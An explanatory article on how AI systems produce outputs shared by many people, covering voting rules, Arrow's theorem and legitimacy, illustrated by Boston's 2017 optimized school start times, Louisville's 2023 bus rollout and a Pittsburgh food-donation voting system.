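# AI outputs shared by many people: aggregation, compromise, deliberation and legitimacy

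## When one output has to serve many people

A shared output is a decision, text or rule that must be the same for everyone it affects. A city's school timetable is one example, since a 7:30 start applies even to families that wanted 9:00. Other examples are the wording of a law and the fact-checking note that every reader sees under a public post. AI systems have helped produce shared outputs by computing school timetables, choosing which charity receives a food donation, and drafting statements for divided groups.

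A personalized output can change for one user without changing what others get. If one person wants blunt answers from a chatbot and another wants gentle ones, it can give each person what they want, so they don't have to settle their disagreement. Some outputs fall between personalized and shared. A chatbot's default behaviour, for example, is shared only until its maker lets users change it.

When an output can't be tailored to each person, somebody has to decide whose wishes prevail and by how much. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to respect human preferences, becomes a problem of social choice once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person. Social choice is the field that studies how to turn many people's conflicting preferences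 into one decision.

### How far the likeness to public goods goes

Economists have a related concept, the public good. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it. National defence is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that people may want different levels of defence, but everyone gets whatever level the country produces and nobody can opt out. A playground may be a public bad for some people who live nearby. So far, this is the same situation as that of the family with the 7:30 start.

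Economists mostly worry about whether a public good will exist at all. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But each would do better still by letting the other pay, so neither pays and there is no station. A school district, by contrast, will publish some timetable whatever happens, and the dispute is over which one. The incentive to lie is also different. A person who may have to pay for a public good gains by understating how much she wants it, while a parent who only has to report how badly a timetable would hurt her gains by overstating the harm.

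A shared output doesn't have to be non-rival or non-excludable, the two properties economists use to define a public good. Food is rival, since a truckload sent to one pantry can't go to the others, but everyone shares the decision about where to send it. Similarly, a company can exclude non-subscribers from a chatbot even though all its subscribers are subject to the same default rules.

### What personalization can settle

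Personalization can remove a lot of disagreement, even when the companies doing it have different interests from their users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* for a model of a market where several AI providers compete for users who want different things, and each provider has its own stake in what the users do. One of their examples is a drug manufacturer that offers a diagnostic assistant and has a reason to steer doctors towards its own products. In the model, each provider commits to a policy for conversations. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its model and takes an action.

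In the personalized version of the game, a provider can commit to a different policy for each user. The result for this version assumes Weak Market Alignment, a condition with two parts. First, every provider's interests must split, at least roughly, into separate pieces, one for each user. Second, each user's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for one person or group, must roughly equal a weighted mixture of the pieces that concern her, with no negative weights. No single provider has to share her goals. Under this condition, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information common to the providers meeting the condition. The proof is by contradiction. If a user were doing worse than this, some provider could profit by offering a better policy to her alone. Other users would see no change, so the provider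 would lose nothing elsewhere, and the original situation could not have been an equilibrium.

That last step fails when each provider must offer everyone the same anonymous policy, as with a model anyone can download. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers who know a fact and two identical users who want it. The first provider wants user 1 to act on the fact, but cares more that user 2 stays ignorant and does nothing. The second provider wants the reverse. Suppose keeping one user ignorant matters twice as much to each provider as informing the other. Then a provider's utility is 2/3 if both users stay ignorant and 1/3 if both learn the fact. Under a single public policy, any information that reaches one user also reaches the other, so both providers keep quiet and each user ends up with almost nothing, even though one provider wanted to inform her.

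The guarantee holds again under a stronger condition, in which every provider's interests are roughly a non-negative mixture of the users' own utilities, plus some further assumptions. One assumption that suffices is that providers can reveal everything they know. In another variant, users say who they are in their first message, which in effect allows personalization. Collina and colleagues also checked both conditions against survey answers, with American demographic groups standing in for users and language models for providers. The stronger condition fitted worse, with errors some 30 to 40% larger. Because the language models were not competing for users, the test bears on whether the conditions are plausible but leaves open whether real markets behave this way.

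None of this helps with the timetable, because in the model a user's utility depends on her own action and the state of the world, not on what other users do. Even under an anonymous policy, each user asks her own questions and acts alone. A parent can't adopt her preferred start time on her own. School would still start at 7:30 even if an AI system wrote her a personal explanation of the timetable or found childcare to fit around it.

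### Three approaches

Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one choice by a fixed rule, such as a vote. It takes the preferences and the options as given. Compromise-seeking means looking for, or writing, an option that people who disagree can all accept, so it can add an option nobody had proposed. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and information before a choice is made, and their preferences may change as a result.

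Real procedures mix these methods freely. A group can talk for a day, have someone draft a compromise, and then vote on the draft. Most procedures eventually need a rule for choosing, and which rule they use matters a great deal.

### One timetable, five rules

In 2017, Boston had an optimization program draw up its school start times. In a much smaller version of that problem, a city has three equal-sized groups of families and three possible timetables. Timetable X is excellent for the first two groups and nearly worthless to the third. Y is middling for everyone, and Z lies between X and Y. The table gives each group's utility, followed by the totals that the various rules use.

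| Timetable | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Borda points | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 120 | 1 | 7 | 241 | 14,400 | 1 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 180 | 216,000 | 60 |
| Z | 90 | 90 | 40 | 6 | 220 | 324,000 | 40 |

Groups 1 and 2 rank the timetables X, Z, Y. Group 3 ranks them Y, Z, X.

Majority voting compares the options two at a time and prefers the one that more voters prefer. X beats both Y and Z by two groups to one, so X wins. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, here three for first, two for second and one for third. X wins again with 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, ahead of Z with 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and Y with 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest total utility, which is also X, with 241.

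The Nash product picks the option with the largest product of utilities. Multiplying penalizes any option that leaves someone near zero. X scores 120 × 120 × 1 = 14,400 and Z scores 90 × 90 × 40 = 324,000, so Z wins. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best. The worst-off group gets 1 under X, 40 under Z and 60 under Y, so Y wins.

So five reasonable rules produce three different timetables from the same nine numbers. A defender of X can point out that moving to Z takes 60 away from the first two groups to give the third 39. A defender of Z can reply that a timetable worth 1 to a third of the city hardly serves the city as a whole. Arithmetic alone can't settle this disagreement. Researchers have run experiments on which of these rules people regard as a fair compromise, but which rule is right is a separate question.

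Borda selects the most polarizing timetable of the three, which is a little surprising. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable options over polarizing ones, and reports the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. But last place earns one point whether the option is slightly disappointing or a disaster, and with only three options a solid two-thirds majority can outweigh the minority's last-place rankings.

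### What the rules assume about comparing people

The example makes the large assumption that a utility of 60 means the same for one group as for another. If each group reported on its own private scale, the numbers might not be comparable. Changing group 3's scale but not its ranking, then applying every rule again, can show which rules depend on this assumption. The second column of winners below shows the results after multiplying all of group 3's utilities by ten, and the third shows the results after adding 100 to each of them instead.

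| Rule | Original | Group 3 × 10 | Group 3 + 100 | What has to be comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | X | X | X | Nothing beyond each ranking |
| Borda count | X | X | X | Nothing beyond each ranking |
| Utilitarian sum | X | Y | X | The size of gains and losses |
| Nash product | Z | Z | X | Nothing, but each group needs a meaningful zero |
| Maximin | Y | Z | X | Levels: who is worse off than whom |

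Stretching or shifting a group's scale never changes the winner under majority voting or Borda, because both use only rankings. Borda does count each step in any group's ranking as one point, which is a crude substitute for comparing strengths of feeling. The sum needs a common unit, so that a gain of 10 to one group can offset a loss of 10 to another, but where each group's scale begins doesn't matter. Under the Nash product, stretching one group's scale multiplies all three products by the same factor and leaves the winner the same, but shifting the scale changes the winner. Somebody therefore has to define zero, for example as "no better than having no agreed timetable". Maximin depends on who is worst off, and stretching or shifting a scale can change that.

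Whether such comparisons make sense is an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow held that adding one person's utility to another's seems to make no sense. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* argues that comparing utilities between people is legitimate in the theory of voting. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue for sums in particular, using a result from the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then those preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them again requires comparing utilities between people.

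People may also misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody gains by doing this. Summing self-reported numbers is far from strategyproof, because group 3 can lift Y's total to 320, well past X's, just by claiming that Y is worth 200 to it. Borda can be manipulated in subtler ways. If group 3 pretends to like Z best, Z's score rises from 6 to 7 and ties with X. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that always names a single winner, accepts any rankings and can elect at least three different options is open to manipulation, unless it hands the choice to one voter.

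### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting gave a clear answer about the timetables. It does not always. Take three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Because of it, whoever sets the order of the votes can influence the result. If the group first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins, but if it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

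Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule for combining rankings could do better. He laid down some conditions, each of which looks modest:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose preferences always prevail.
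- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

He then proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second condition, and Borda breaks the fifth. In the timetable example, when group 3 moved Z above Y, X went from beating Z to tying with it, even though nobody had changed how they ranked X against Z.

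Some political theorists, following William Riker, have gone far beyond what Arrow proved in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible pattern of rankings and that use no information except rankings. If either requirement is relaxed, there are ways to avoid the impossibility result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first with three bears who must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa bear wants it as hot as possible and Mama bear as cold as possible, while Baby bear likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each bear likes an option less the further it lies from that bear's favourite on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority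 voting never cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins, so the bears eat warm porridge. Deliberation may help, since people who discuss a problem sometimes come to arrange the options along the same line, and Christian List and others have found some evidence of this.

The other way out is to collect more than rankings. If people grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades. Numerical utilities allow more rules, including the sum and maximin, but these rules also need some comparison between people. Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities without any such comparison do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

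Arrow's problem doesn't arise in the timetable example. The options lie along a line from X through Z to Y, and every group's preferences are single-peaked on it, so majority voting produces a coherent ranking. The trouble is that the median voter prefers X, which is at one end of the line. The five rules differ in how much weight they give to a minority's loss, and people would have to settle that question even without Arrow's theorem.

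### Legitimacy, and the people who lose

People use "legitimate" in two senses and often switch between them when arguing about AI in public decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe that it is. In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether the exercise of power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard should cover only how a decision was made or also how good it is.

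In the descriptive sense, a single decision has perceived legitimacy to the extent that the people affected see it or its process as fair and worth accepting. It has justified legitimacy if they have good reason to see it that way. A decision can have either kind without the other. A district might use a defensible rule, publish all of it, and still meet a furious crowd. Another might win quiet acceptance for a timetable that sacrificed one neighbourhood's interests, because nobody there learned what the program was maximizing. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, and its results are relevant to justified legitimacy but can't establish it. David Beetham, a critic of Weber, argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a more demanding test than whether people believe it is legitimate.

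The hardest test of perceived legitimacy is losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision by those whose preferred option lost, because winners have an easy reason to call a process fair. Who loses depends on which timetable the rule selects. Under X only group 3 misses its favourite, but it ends up 59 points short. Under Y groups 1 and 2 both miss theirs, by 60 points each. Under Z every family loses, since nobody ranked Z first, but no group falls short by more than 30 points. A city would choose X to minimise the number of losers and Z to minimise the largest shortfall. Whether group 3 would accept X if it thought the vote had been fair is a question for experiments on losers' consent.

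## A school timetable set by optimization: Boston, 2017

Boston's 2017 timetable covered 125 public schools, and families never voted on it. Officials at Boston Public Schools (BPS), the city's school district, chose the goals and decided how much each should count. A computer program searched for the start times with the best total score. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the program for a competition that BPS launched in the winter of 2016, which they won. BPS used the program to redraw its bus routes and kept the new routes. In December 2017 it also published new start times, but withdrew them after parents protested.

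### Why start times affect the number of buses

One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (Banerjee and Smilowitz, 2019) gives the example of two schools with two bus routes each. If both schools start at the same time, the district needs four buses. If one starts 45 minutes earlier, two buses can finish its routes and then run the other school's. In general, a district needs as many buses as the largest number of routes running at once, counting the drive from one route to the next.

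Boston had spread its schools over three start times, 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, since 1990. Under the 1990 policy, schools were supposed to rotate through these slots every five years, but nobody enforced this, and most still had their 1990 times in 2017. Staff drew up the bus routes by hand, and transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

The MIT team first worked on the routes, without changing start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a program that assigns students to stops, links the stops into trips, and produces several alternative sets of trips for each school. Sets that use fewer buses have longer rides. The program then picks one set per school so that buses can go on to serve other schools as often as possible. The cheapest routes for one school can be bad for the city if they tie up buses that another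 school needs. In simulated districts, giving the program two sets per school to choose from, instead of one, cut the number of buses by 20%.

The program's routes for Boston needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes drawn by hand. BPS took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, to make the transition smoother, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Bertsimas and colleagues put the saving at $5 million a year. BPS later estimated it at $3 to $5 million, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*. The team also found a solution with new start times that needed only 450 buses.

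### What the program minimized

There were too many possible timetables to calculate bus costs for each one (John Hanlon, the district's operations chief, put the number at 1.8 octodecillion), so the team used a stand-in. For every pair of schools and every pair of start times, it calculated a number that is low when a bus can finish a trip for one school and soon begin a trip for the other. The team expressed its other goals in the same form, as penalties on one school's start time or on a combination of two schools' start times. For example, it penalized high school start times before 8:00, and it could also keep large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time and crowding the same transit stops.

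The program added these penalties up after multiplying each by a weight:

total cost = w₁ × bus costs + w₂ × early high school starts + w₃ × late elementary dismissals + …

The algorithm searches for a low total by taking one school or a small group of schools and finding the best times for them while holding all the others fixed. It repeats this with other groups until the total stops falling. The result depends on the starting timetable, so it helps to run the search several times from random timetables and keep the best result.

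The weights reflected the officials' judgement. Doubling w₂ means accepting twice as much extra bus cost to spare a high school student an early start. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for BPS, which picked one of the resulting timetables. Martin told MuckRock that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" but "will restrict your options to the good options". That is fair if "good" means good by the goals on the list.

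The formula resembles the utilitarian sum, but it adds up policy goals rather than families' utilities. BPS did try using families' preferences, asking parents and staff to rate every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The ratings were then rescaled so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, and a parent's answers counted twice as much as a staff member's. A parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start could therefore have the same scores as a parent who would find it mildly annoying.

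BPS gave up on maximizing the average score for other reasons. Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but parents disagreed widely even within a single school, and each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. Officials turned to broader aims that had come up in their consultations. They wanted high schools to start after 8:00 and elementary schools to finish before 4:00. They also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-education students and put the savings into classrooms, and to do all of this equitably. In December 2017 the School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously that future timetables should optimize these criteria.

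### Who gained and who lost

The proposed timetable did very well on the officials' goals. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The share of high schools starting after 8:00 would have risen from 27% to 94%. A later account by the project team, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, puts the additional saving at $12 million a year. It also reports that 85% of schools would have changed their start times, with a median change of one hour.

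One of the losers was the Henderson School in Dorchester, whose start time was to move from 8:30 to 7:15. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* describes a three-year-old student who used a feeding tube and travelled with a walker and a nurse, and whose family already needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The Henderson taught children with special medical and behavioural needs alongside other students from kindergarten to twelfth grade, so it was both a high school, which BPS wanted to start later, and the kind of school to which BPS had promised special consideration. Its parents and staff had overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30.

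In a weighted sum, enough savings elsewhere can outweigh any penalty for an early start at the Henderson, unless officials make the school's start time a fixed constraint. WBUR suggested that the search for transport savings may have moved some schools to much earlier start times, though BPS did not explain the Henderson's early start.

Other schools faced larger changes. Seventeen, mostly elementary and K-8 schools, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. The Mendell Elementary School's dismissal was to move from 4:10 to 1:55. One father there, a lawyer whose wife also worked, expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. Many high school students were pleased, and so was a Henderson mother who looked forward to having her children home earlier. But a petition against the plan gathered more than 4,500 signatures in about three days.

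### Why the routes survived and the start times did not

Hostility to algorithms can't be the whole explanation, although some protesters carried signs reading "Families not algorithms". BPS kept using the same program's bus routes, which had cut the fleet without lengthening the average ride, whereas the new start times would have rearranged working days and childcare across most of the city. This contrast is the best evidence that the size of individual losses mattered. In its own account, the team also blames the size of the change and the vocal opposition from schools that stood to lose. Many of the angry parents told WBUR that they supported later high school starts but didn't see why their own schools had to move so far.

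Short notice is a weaker explanation, because BPS published the times about nine months before they were due to take effect, a reasonable period for finding childcare. But parents had no chance to respond to their own school's time before BPS announced it as a decision. Roy Karp, a Henderson father, called it a "fait accompli".

Boston Public Schools (BPS) did consult people about start times. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a BPS presentation to the School Committee, lists survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, 17 events with more than 300 community members, and 1,660 responses to an online form. But the district mostly asked about general priorities and preferred times. People could agree that teenagers need more sleep without agreeing that the Henderson should open at 7:15, and they had no way of knowing that the first might lead to the second. William Eger, a BPS project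 manager, told K-12 Dive that parents needed more engagement to understand the trade-offs. Better explanation might have helped, but it wouldn't have provided the two more hours of childcare that the Mendell father needed.

The role of unequal power to protest is harder to test. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change start times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. In their data, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the BPS survey, so disadvantaged families may also have been heard less in December. But they don't break down the protesters by income, and the schools that lost out included one for children with serious disabilities. The two explanations are compatible, since large losses can explain why people protested and unequal power may explain whose protests officials heard.

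The designers defended their plan by arguing that the old timetable was unfair. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely to start before 7:30, even though research suggests that early starts harm them more. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The high school figures are the stronger evidence, because it isn't obvious that a later start is an advantage for young children, and BPS itself wanted elementary schools to finish earlier. Withdrawing the plan also harmed the teenagers who kept their early starts. They had less reason to come to meetings, since nobody was taking away anything they already had.

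### Limiting the largest change

Officials could have set the program to protect individual schools from large changes. Banerjee and Smilowitz worked with another urban district that wanted this protection. They measure a school's loss by how many minutes its start time moves, and apply minimax (maximin applied to losses), which picks the timetable that makes the largest loss to any school as small as possible.

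Suppose a district can save the same number of buses either by shifting one school's start time by 135 minutes or by shifting four schools' start times by 40 minutes each. A rule that minimizes the total change would shift the one school, because shifting all four adds up to 160 minutes. A minimax rule, which minimizes the largest change at any one school, would shift the four.

Plain minimax scores a timetable only by the change at the worst-off school. If one school has to move by 40 minutes in every possible timetable, leaving the other schools alone scores the same as moving them all by 40 minutes too. Banerjee and Smilowitz therefore also use a lexicographic version, which minimizes the largest change, then the second largest, and so on.

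They tested the rules on ten simulated districts with 15 schools each. The table shows the results when the schools' existing start times were split evenly among 8:15, 8:45 and 9:20. Every timetable used the fewest buses possible.

| What the program minimizes besides buses | Average change (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 29.7 | 22.5 |
| Largest change | 22.6 | 18.3 |
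| Largest change, then second largest, and so on | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Total change | 16.9 | 18.7 |

All three rules for limiting disruption reduced it without adding a bus, because many different timetables can run with the same minimum number of buses. Minimizing the total change gave the lowest average but spread the changes less evenly than the lexicographic rule did. When Banerjee and Smilowitz allowed eight extra buses in districts where every school had started at 8:45, minimizing the total left many more schools' start times unchanged but moved some by 30 or 35 minutes.

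Under minimax, any timetable with the same number of buses and a smaller largest change would have ranked above Boston's plan, which moved 22 schools by two hours or more. Banerjee and Smilowitz didn't run their model on Boston, so it is unknown how much smaller the largest change could have been. The MIT program could also penalize changes from existing times, an option the team says it explored with BPS. But the program added up the penalties across schools, so a timetable with one large change could still score better than one with several small changes.

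If change is the only loss that counts, the old timetable is the best one under minimax, because it changes nobody's start time. Even with a fixed bus budget, the rule favours schools that had good start times in 1990. Banerjee and Smilowitz's formulas allow a remedy, since a district can assign a loss to keeping a bad start time and a gain to a welcome move. The worst-off school might then be a high school stuck at 7:20 instead of an elementary school facing a new schedule. Officials would still have to decide what counts as a loss, and that decision can matter as much as the choice between minimax and minimising the total loss.

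### Boston since 2017

Boston Public Schools at first said the new timetable was delayed while the district adjusted the weights and constraints, but never put it into effect. In the district's list of start times for 2018–19, Boston Latin Academy, which teaches high school students, opens at 7:20 a.m. and Bates Elementary finishes at 4:10 p.m.

The district has since changed many start times to improve its bus service. According to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* (2025), reforms since 2022 have aligned almost all schools to 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same three slots as in 1990, so that most buses can make three runs each morning. The MIT team's simulations had suggested that more flexible start times in the middle slot would save another 1 to 2% of costs. In March 2025, 94% of morning trips were on time, the best month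 since the Covid-19 pandemic began. The city credits the new start times, a GPS app, and new contracts with drivers and the bus company, among other changes, so the timetable's contribution is unclear. It presents the alignment as a way to improve efficiency and does not mention later starts for teenagers.

### Louisville, 2023

AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the MIT group, later designed start times and bus routes for Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, which has about 93,000 students. The district, which was short of bus drivers, introduced the new start times and routes on 9 August 2023, together with a new plan for assigning students to schools. The last child got home at 10 p.m., and the district cancelled classes for more than a week, as Government Technology reported in *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools*. By 2024 Hanlon, formerly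 of BPS, was AlphaRoute's chief executive.

Louisville's school district commissioned an independent audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, which reproduces the instructions that officials gave AlphaRoute. Officials allowed all schools' start times to change, by "ideally 1 hour" at most. They answered "60?" when asked how many seconds to allow per stop, and AlphaRoute noted 30. They wrote "15-20?" for how many minutes early buses should reach school, and AlphaRoute noted 5. In Boston, the MIT team had scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes early so that one delay would be less likely to spread to the next trip. Louisville had less slack and a more complicated timetable, with three main start times and six minor ones, and most buses had to make at least three runs each morning.

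Officials left the transportation department out of planning, and the school board approved the start times in March 2023, before AlphaRoute had finished a first round of routes. The auditors found that presentations to the board focused on goals and gave few details about the trade-offs. The plan only partly met its goal of more sleep for teenagers, because 13 of 30 high schools still started before 8:30. Days before the launch, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

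AlphaRoute disputes the audit's conclusion that it overlooked thousands of students, including nearly all of those at two schools. Hanlon told Louisville Public Media (2024) that this was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a stop. He also said that AlphaRoute had delivered a complete plan in May, before the district asked for another based on new data, and that Prismatic was a competitor. Prismatic replied that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software. The audit's finding about time allowances doesn't depend on who is right about the missing stops, because it comes from the planning spreadsheet that the district and AlphaRoute both filled in.

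Boston's timetable failed because too many people rejected it before anyone had tried it, whereas Louisville's went into operation but buses couldn't keep to it. The Louisville district then decided to stop busing most students to magnet schools, which offer specialized programmes, although the auditors had warned that this would be inequitable. It also chose different routing software, Traversa, with a full rollout planned for the 2026–27 school year, according to WDRB.

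## Dividing food donations by a vote of models: Pittsburgh

Researchers based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University asked donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to settle the trade-offs, and then built a program from their answers. In Boston, officials had decided how much each goal should count, and families saw the result afterwards. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the Pittsburgh project and cites Boston's school start times as an example of what happens when designers overlook a community's needs.

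Shops and other businesses call 412 Food Rescue when they have food that is about to expire. The charity chooses an organization to receive it and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer signs up to drive. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organization was convenient, so a fifth of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly and give dispatchers less to do. But many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer neighbourhoods can mean longer drives for volunteers.

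### Building a model of each person

The project ran for a year and began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). In earlier interviews, people had identified factors they thought relevant, including travel time, the number of clients an organization serves, the poverty rate and income in its neighbourhood, and how long ago it last received a donation.

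In the first session, each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of organizations and said which should get the donation. A typical choice might be between a pantry ten minutes away in a comfortable area and a shelter forty minutes away in a poor one. From these answers the researchers fitted a model, which is a list of weights for scoring any organization:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

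Fitting means finding the weights that make the participant's actual choices most likely, assuming that people usually pick the higher-scoring option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when two scores are close. The score represents how much good the participant thinks a donation would do, not how much she would gain from it.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons afterward. The 15 who stayed to the end then compared their fitted model with their own rule, without being told which was which. Ten chose the fitted model. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models matched between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust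 his case-by-case answers.

### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the eligible organizations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also decided how many votes each group should have. All but one thought the number should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, donors included, put donors last or tied for last, because donors have no part in the process after they hand over the food. The members of each group split its votes evenly, so out of 100 votes each staff member had about 15, each recipient organization had 3 and each donor had fewer than 2.

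Suppose three pantries could take a carload of bread. Pantry A is close by in a fairly well-off area, C is far away in a very poor one, and B is in between on both counts. For simplicity, assume also that all the models within a group agree. In each vote, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none, which produces the same order as awarding three, two and one.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
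|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | B, A, C | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 130 | 67 |

B wins, although A has more first places. Unlike in the timetable example, no option has a majority of first places, and the middle option wins.

The program leaves the final choice to a dispatcher. It shows the dispatcher the twelve organizations with the most points, how each group ranked them on average, and the factors on which each organization stands out.

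### Who would have received the food

Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018. For each donation, they compared the organization the dispatcher had chosen with the one the models' vote ranked first.

| | Dispatchers | Vote of models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
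| Share of donations going to the lower half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Picking recipients at random spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. But random choice does nothing to favour poorer areas, and the dispatchers' choices had roughly matched the mix of areas that the organizations serve. The modest shift towards poorer areas, about three percentage points in the median poverty rate, therefore came from the weights in people's models.

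The food went to needier places and also travelled less far, probably because the dispatchers hadn't been trading one goal against the other very carefully. Lee and colleagues suggest that they tended to remember organizations they had recently sent food to and choose them again. As with Boston's hand-drawn bus routes, there was room to improve on several goals at once, which makes agreement easier than it would be if every gain for one group meant a loss for another.

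The simulation left out organizations that were closed or couldn't take a given type of food, but a real pantry might turn down a delivery for other reasons, or no volunteer might want the trip. The Gini index also treats every organization as equal, but those in the study served from 20 to 500 people a month, so an even split among organizations can be quite uneven among the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next.

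### What participants said about fairness and trust

Every participant said the program and the charity itself seemed fairer and more trustworthy because the charity was open and included several groups. A volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the choices hard to make themselves. Almost all were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final decision, and one staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which pantry loves peaches and makes peach pies.

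The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned from the volunteers' models that priorities varied a lot and that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

One volunteer had a more mixed reaction after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the program fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had. Showing people how others voted can evidently make them think less of the people running a procedure even as it improves their opinion of the procedure itself.

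This is encouraging but weak evidence that the participants saw the system as legitimate. They had volunteered for the study, and the researchers who interviewed them had built the system. One donor said he found the program fair partly because he had come to know and trust those researchers. No one had yet lost a donation because of the system.

### The Moral Machine voting system

The method came from work on self-driving cars. Visitors to the website Moral Machine chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare, such as an elderly couple crossing the road or a family inside the car. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these choices by 1.3 million people to build a system that could decide new cases.

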